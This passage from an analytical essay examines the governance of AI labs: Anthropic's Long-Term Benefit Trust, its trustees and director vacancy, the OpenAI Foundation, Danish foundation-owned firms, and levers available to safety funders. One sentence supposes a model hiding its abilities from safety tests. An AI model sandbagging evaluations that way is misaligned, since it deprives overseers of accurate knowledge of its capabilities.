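| Kanika Bahl | Global development | 2023 | By October 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism organizations | 2023 | By October 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the research institute RAND | 2023 | December 2023, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
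| Paul Christiano | Alignment research | 2023 | April 2024, to join the US AI Safety Institute |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | August 2026, to become an Anthropic executive |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Summer 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics | October 2026 | Still serving |

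Five of the nine trustees have left in about three years, which is a lot for a body meant to think long term. Matheny left for much the same reason that Muehlhauser gave for leaving Anthropic's board, so a trust doesn't prevent that kind of conflict. But the trustees could appoint someone to replace Matheny, whereas Open Philanthropy had no known right to replace Muehlhauser.

Cuéllar's departure raises a different concern because he left to work for Anthropic. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Cuéllar became the company's first chief global affairs officer after about seven months as a trustee. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced his work on the trust. Still, the trust keeps its members from holding Anthropic shares so that they can judge the company independently, and a trustee who hopes to work there also has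 a financial interest in it. Requiring trustees to wait two years before taking a job at Anthropic would remove most of the temptation.

The trustees elect new trustees by majority vote to one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. They must give advance notice to the board's nominating committee, which includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. When it announced Cuéllar's appointment, Anthropic wrote that trustees choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic". Consultation gives the company much less power than a veto would, but trustees with day jobs elsewhere may come to rely on its suggestions, especially when they need someone who understands AI.

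### The trust's directors and the vacancy of 2026

The trust chose its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024. Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, followed in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in 2026. Anthropic didn't say who had appointed Liddell, but loops inferred by elimination that the trust had. The trust therefore had its four directors by April 2026.

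Kreps resigned in May, presumably over a conflict of interest, and his seat was still empty in early October. The trust's four directors could have outvoted the rest of the board if they agreed, but the remaining three could only tie with Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. The charter at that time let the chief executive break ties, so the two Amodeis and Razavi could have passed a motion that all three of the trust's directors opposed.

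The rule had an exception for votes in which the chief executive had a conflict of interest. This would presumably cover his own dismissal, but a motion to dismiss him would have failed on a tie anyway. Nothing public suggests that the board ever split this way, and the trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat. An Anthropic employee had earlier defended the trust's pace in an online discussion, saying it was fine to take a few months to find the right person. That is reasonable for most appointments, but harder to defend when each month without a director leaves the final say with the chief executive.

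### Are the trustees the right people?

In its registration statement, Anthropic describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Since Christiano left in 2024, no trustee has been known mainly for AI safety. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body, and expects it to run the company once enough founders have gone.

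The directors it has elected are also mostly experienced executives. Two of them, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Neither is an AI researcher, but Narasimhan runs a company that must show regulators its drugs are safe before selling them. That could be useful preparation for deciding whether to release a model.

Stubbs's background partly answers the criticism. He uses AI in his research and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. Daniela Amodei praised his record of following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". That is a good quality in a trustee, but he would probably still need help to judge whether a test could detect a model that was hiding its abilities. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, trustees without the knowledge to judge such tests have formal authority over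 the board but little real authority over technical safety.

Others doubt that directors chosen for their experience of running large companies would ever dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. Toner, by comparison, had worked on AI policy for years and was willing to act against Altman. Anthropic employees have replied that the company's leaders may influence the trustees but can't appoint a majority of the board. One employee wrote that he trusted the current leadership but still thought it extremely important to have a binding way to stop the company from gradually giving shareholders more weight.

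This reply is right about who formally elects the directors, but it doesn't show that the trustees would use that power, and there is no public record of them doing so against the founders' wishes. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy researcher at Cornell, told the Associated Press (in a story republished by ABC News) that a public benefit company is really tested when the benefit is costly. At the listing ceremony, Dario Amodei said that an obsession with safety had been part of Anthropic "from the start", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first* (2026). If so, the trustees may have had nothing to overrule. The trust would matter most under a later chief executive who cared less about safety, and nobody can observe that yet.

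### The OpenAI Foundation

On paper, the OpenAI Foundation has more power over its company than Anthropic's trust does.

| | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in the company | None | About 26% after the 2025 conversion |
| Directors it chooses | Four of seven, one with an extra approval | All |
| Members also on the company's board | None listed | Nine of 11 |
| Direct power over releases | None known | Can stop them through its safety committee |
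| Outside enforcement | No known role for a regulator | Two attorneys general |

The Foundation's stake gives it a reason to hesitate before delaying a model. Its shares were worth about $130 billion at the conversion. If a long delay reduced the company's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose $6.5 billion that it could have spent on medical research or on making society more resilient to AI. Its directors wouldn't lose any money personally, but they might believe that the grants would do more good than the delay. Anthropic's trustees don't face that choice, because their trust loses nothing if the company's value falls.

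Critics object more strongly to the overlap between OpenAI's two boards. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the Foundation is unlikely to dismiss the company's directors unless they are already deeply divided.

One advantage of the overlap is that the Foundation's directors hear what the company's directors hear. Anthropic's trustees hear some of it only secondhand. OpenAI has tried to combine the two approaches by giving Kolter and Christiano votes on the Foundation's board and observer seats on the company's. They can attend the company's meetings without sharing responsibility for its commercial decisions. The Foundation would be better placed to overrule the company if more of its directors had this arrangement and fewer voted on both boards.

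Opinions also differ on how long the current powers will last. Fried, an expert interviewed by Fortune (2026), thought the Foundation's duty to focus on safety and its veto rights were still meaningful, but he was more concerned about OpenAI's plans to go public. He wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement if the structure made it hard to get a reasonable price for its shares. Anthropic's listing makes such a request harder to justify, because investors bought a record amount of stock in a company whose board they can't control.

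Fried compared OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. In 2022 that board sued to stop Unilever from selling the brand's business in Israel, but a judge refused to block the sale. The independent board had duties and contractual rights, but no power to choose the people who ran Unilever. The OpenAI Foundation can choose the people who run its company, so it shouldn't need to sue if its directors are willing to act.

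### Companies owned by foundations

Foundations have controlled large businesses in northern Europe for generations. Danish examples include the drug company Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk. Typically, a founder gives a controlling stake to what economists call an industrial foundation, which has no owners, and the foundation's board elects the company's directors.

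In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Thomsen and Rose (2004) compared listed Danish companies and found that those controlled by foundations performed no worse than the others, and perhaps slightly better, even though nobody in charge of them gets rich if they do well. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues (2018) found that foundations kept their stakes for longer than other owners, and that the companies they owned borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer.

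These results are encouraging financially, since they show that a foundation can keep control of a competitive company for decades. Their implications for safety are less clear, because a foundation that rarely replaces managers may be patient or may be too close to them to notice a problem.

*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) measured how separate Danish foundations were from their companies, for example by checking whether the same people sat on both boards. Companies did better financially when the separation was greater. Hansmann and Thomsen suggested that people who oversee a company from outside judge it more objectively, much as an owner would. This supports the critics of OpenAI's overlapping boards and the case for Anthropic's separate trustees. However, the finding is a correlation, and a foundation may put its own people on a company's board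 because the company is already in trouble.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls about 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk with about 28% of the shares. In 2025, it wanted sweeping changes because it thought the company's board was responding too slowly to competition in weight-loss drugs. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair became chair of the company's board as well. A foundation can therefore get its way against a sitting board, but this one did so because it wanted the company to compete harder.

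The comparison with AI labs has other limits. The studies measured profits, debt and survival, and a safety foundation might have to accept worse results on each. Many Danish foundations have a duty to preserve the company, so helping the business often serves the foundation's purpose. A public authority also supervises them, but nobody is known to supervise Anthropic's trust. Founders usually set up foundations for companies that were already profitable and didn't need hundreds of billions of dollars from outsiders. The foundation-owned companies that survived may also have been unusually strong from the start.

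### What a safety funder can contribute

A funder's money gives it the most influence before the governance structure is set up. An investor who put $30 million into Anthropic's $124 million first round in 2021 would have supplied 24% of it and could reasonably have asked for a trust in return. The same sum is 0.03% of Anthropic's net proceeds from its listing. Anthropic created the trust's shares two years after that first round, and there is no public evidence that Tallinn or any other safety funder made an investment conditional on them.

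The funder should bargain over the details as well as the existence of a trust, and Anthropic's experience suggests several:

- Anthropic's critics spent years guessing at the rules for overruling the trust, so the lab should publish the whole trust agreement from the beginning.
- The chief executive should have no tie-breaking vote while one of the trust's seats is empty.
- At least two trustees should have worked on the safety of AI systems, with money to hire technical staff who report only to the trustees.
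- Anyone who wants to override the trust should have to announce it publicly and wait, perhaps for six months.

The last of these would prevent a repeat of the five days in November 2023 when OpenAI's directors had to decide under the threat of losing the whole staff. Six months would give the trustees time to explain their reasons, and employees time to consider them without fearing that the company would collapse within days. Founders and employees who were determined to remove the trustees could still do so.

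A funder can also suggest candidates. Shah was once a managing director of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, so safety funders and Anthropic's first trustees knew some of the same people. A funder's employee would be a poor choice, because the funder's policy work could force that person to leave, as happened with Matheny and RAND. An independent researcher whom the funder trusts would have fewer conflicts of interest. The funder couldn't tell this person how to vote, and it would have no right to choose anyone after the first appointments.

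At a lab that already has a trust, the trust's technical staff may be the easiest thing for a funder to pay for. Five people at $1 million a year each would cost $5 million a year, which many safety funders could afford and which would be a very small expense for a large lab. If one funder paid for all of them, the staff might worry about pleasing it, so several funders should share the cost and commit the money years in advance. The trustees would also have to want the help, and the lab would have to let outsiders see confidential test results.

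Funders of a new lab can withhold their money until the trust is written into the charter. A single funder that does this may lose its place to an investor who makes no such demand, but founders would find it harder to refuse if safety funders together supplied most of the first round. The funders would then have to accept that the trustees might choose directors the funders disliked. Anthropic's trustees have so far preferred business executives to alignment researchers, and an outside funder can do little about that except object.
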